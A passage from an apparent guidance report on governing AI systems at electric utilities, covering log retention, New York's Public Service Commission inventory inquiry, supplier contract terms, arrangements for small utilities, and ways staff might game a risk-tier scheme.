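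EU law sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk AI systems, which is too short for a grid. An engineer who investigates a bad recommendation in December will want to know how the AI behaved the previous winter, so the company should keep the switching log for at least two years. It should store the log where neither the AI nor its supplier can alter it.

A good log shows what the system read and did, but it may not show why. CISA warns that errors are harder to diagnose and correct when a model's decisions are difficult to understand. Engineers can partly find out why by rerunning the saved version with one input changed. If the adviser no longer recommends opening the town link when they correct a faulty flow reading, that reading probably caused the recommendation. If the model's output varies between runs on the same input, they might need to run each version of the input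 100 times and compare how often the recommendation appears.

The company can test its records every three months by having someone outside the project pick three past outputs at random and try to reconstruct them within one working day. This lets the company find a missing software version or an unreadable file before it needs the records for a blackout inquiry.

### New York's inquiry into utilities' AI

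New York's regulators have started by asking what AI the utilities have. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the state's Public Service Commission issued an order on 17 September opening an inquiry. The order contains no findings about how well any company manages AI, despite the word "audits" in the headline.

New York's electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days, or until mid-November, to file "a complete inventory" of their uses of AI, along with their policies and procedures. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will judge these against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", which leaves companies some room to choose one that suits them. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state whether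 each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI.

The commission defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This is broad enough to include a demand forecast from a simple statistical model that a utility has used for 20 years. It makes the list of systems long, but it also makes it harder to leave out a risky system by calling it something other than AI.

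The utilities are reporting on themselves, so their inventories can include only the AI they know about. Staff may use tools that nobody has authorised, which Ofgem calls "shadow AI". *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports that three-quarters of organisations admit they don't fully oversee the accounts of AI agents and other AI tools. That figure covers all industries and appears to come from a security vendor's survey, so it is weak evidence about utilities. A utility could check its inventory against its software purchases, network traffic and a few conversations with field crews.

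An inventory is useful to a regulator even before anyone assesses the systems it lists. If each entry also gave the megawatts affected and the supplier of the underlying model, the commission could see whether several companies depended on the same supplier.

### What to obtain from a supplier

A utility can't work out what a neural network does by reading it, as it could with a wiring diagram, and many suppliers won't share the model at all. Ofgem holds that a company that buys the technology remains responsible for its safety. It advises companies to use the contract to allocate the risks, and expects users to have access to information about how the system could fail and how to recognise a wrong result.

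For a Tier 3 or 4 system, the contract should give the utility:

- the conditions in which the supplier tested the system, the results, and every known way it fails
- a fixed version to test on the utility's own past events
- a list of what the product depends on, including the underlying model, the data feeds and the cloud host
- notice of every change, with the right to delay it and keep the previous version
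- ownership of the logs, in a format that it can read without the supplier's software
- a warning within 24 hours if the product causes a serious fault at any customer's site
- a year of continued service, or a working copy, if the supplier closes or ends the contract

For the third item, Sheh and Stanley mention a promising tool called an "AI bill of materials", which lists an AI system's components. It would let a utility discover that two competing products use the same underlying model.

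Financial terms protect the utility much less than information does. A supplier that charges £200,000 a year might limit its liability to one year's fees. If its product caused a £1 billion blackout, the payment would cover 0.02% of the damage. Even without a limit, a small company could not pay for the damage, and the utility would still have to answer to its regulator.

Some suppliers will refuse these terms, especially those that sell one general-purpose model to millions of customers. The utility can still test such a model from the outside. For example, it can run the same 200 questions every night and investigate if the answers shift, which would reveal many unannounced changes. But these tests can't tell it about a fault at another customer's site, so it should give the product less authority. A model that can change without notice may be acceptable for summarising meeting notes, but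 not for controlling a battery.

### How a small utility can do the same with fewer people

Ofgem accepts less formal arrangements in small organisations, and Jones and colleagues wrote their workbook for small municipal utilities as well as large ones. But small utilities struggle to provide independent challenge. Utility Dive notes that many infrastructure operators have tiny security budgets and no dedicated security staff, so people are less likely to push back when executives are eager to adopt AI.

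A town utility with 12,000 customers and 25 staff might have five Tier 1 tools and a Tier 2 demand forecaster, which would take about 50 hours a year under the scheme above. The general manager can approve the forecaster after one meeting, with notes instead of a formal report. An engineer from a neighbouring utility can act as the challenger, and the town utility can do the same in return.

Assessing a Tier 3 system is harder because it takes 400 hours, a quarter of one person's year. But if ten utilities buy the same product and 300 of those hours go on tests that apply to all of them, they can share those tests. Each then spends 30 hours on the common tests and 100 on its own equipment, staff and fallback. Any fault the common tests miss will be present at all ten utilities, so the reviewers need to add up the megawatts across the group.

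Some exemptions for small companies would be dangerous if applied to AI. New York's draft cybersecurity rules for utilities exempted municipal bodies and regulated companies that generally serve fewer than 50,000 customers, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps to Protect Critical Energy Infrastructure*. The number of customers may be a workable guide to a company's resources but is a poor guide to what its software could do. If a utility had 40,000 customers with a 5-kilowatt battery in each home and no limiter, one bad command could cause a swing of 400 MW.

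A small utility therefore needs the tests, the limiter, the log and the stop command, as well as approval from someone besides the person who proposed the system. A utility that can't manage these even with its neighbours' help can still use AI with less authority. For example, the software could suggest battery schedules a day ahead, and an employee could check and enter them.

### When tiers become paperwork or people game them

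There is good reason to worry that the scheme will become a form-filling exercise. Project teams could learn which words produce a low tier, reviewers could copy last year's text, and the company could end up with more paperwork without safer systems. The unit splits at American power stations and US agencies' narrow reading of "high-impact" support this concern. Ofgem also warns companies to consider whether staff might overreport positive outcomes.

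None of this is direct evidence about AI tiers at utilities, because such schemes are too new. But abandoning tiers wouldn't solve the problem. People can also talk their way past an informal judgement, and there would be no record that they did.

The tiers are harder to game if the company bases them on quantities that others can check, such as megawatts and minutes, instead of on labels such as "decision support". Someone outside the project should set the tier, and a second person could then re-rate 20 systems a year without seeing the first rating. If the two often disagree, either the criteria are unclear or someone is deliberately misapplying them. A cluster of systems just below a tier limit, for example at 290 MW, would also be suspicious.

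Systems wrongly placed in Tier 1 are the biggest danger, since hardly anyone looks at them. If three of the 150 systems there belong in Tier 3, an auditor who checks 15 at random has only about a 27% chance of finding at least one of them. Checking 75 would raise the chance to 88% but take five times as long. It would be more efficient to check the systems that read live grid data, send anything to operational technology, or answer questions from field crews, because a dangerous system is likely to do at least one of these.

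Once a year, the company can remove from the assessment form any question whose answer has never changed a decision, unless the question concerns a rare disaster. After each incident, it can check whether the assessment had listed that failure. If reviewers looked at 50 proposals last year and didn't change the tier, limits or tests for any of them, the board should find out whether the proposals needed no changes or the reviewers had stopped reading them.
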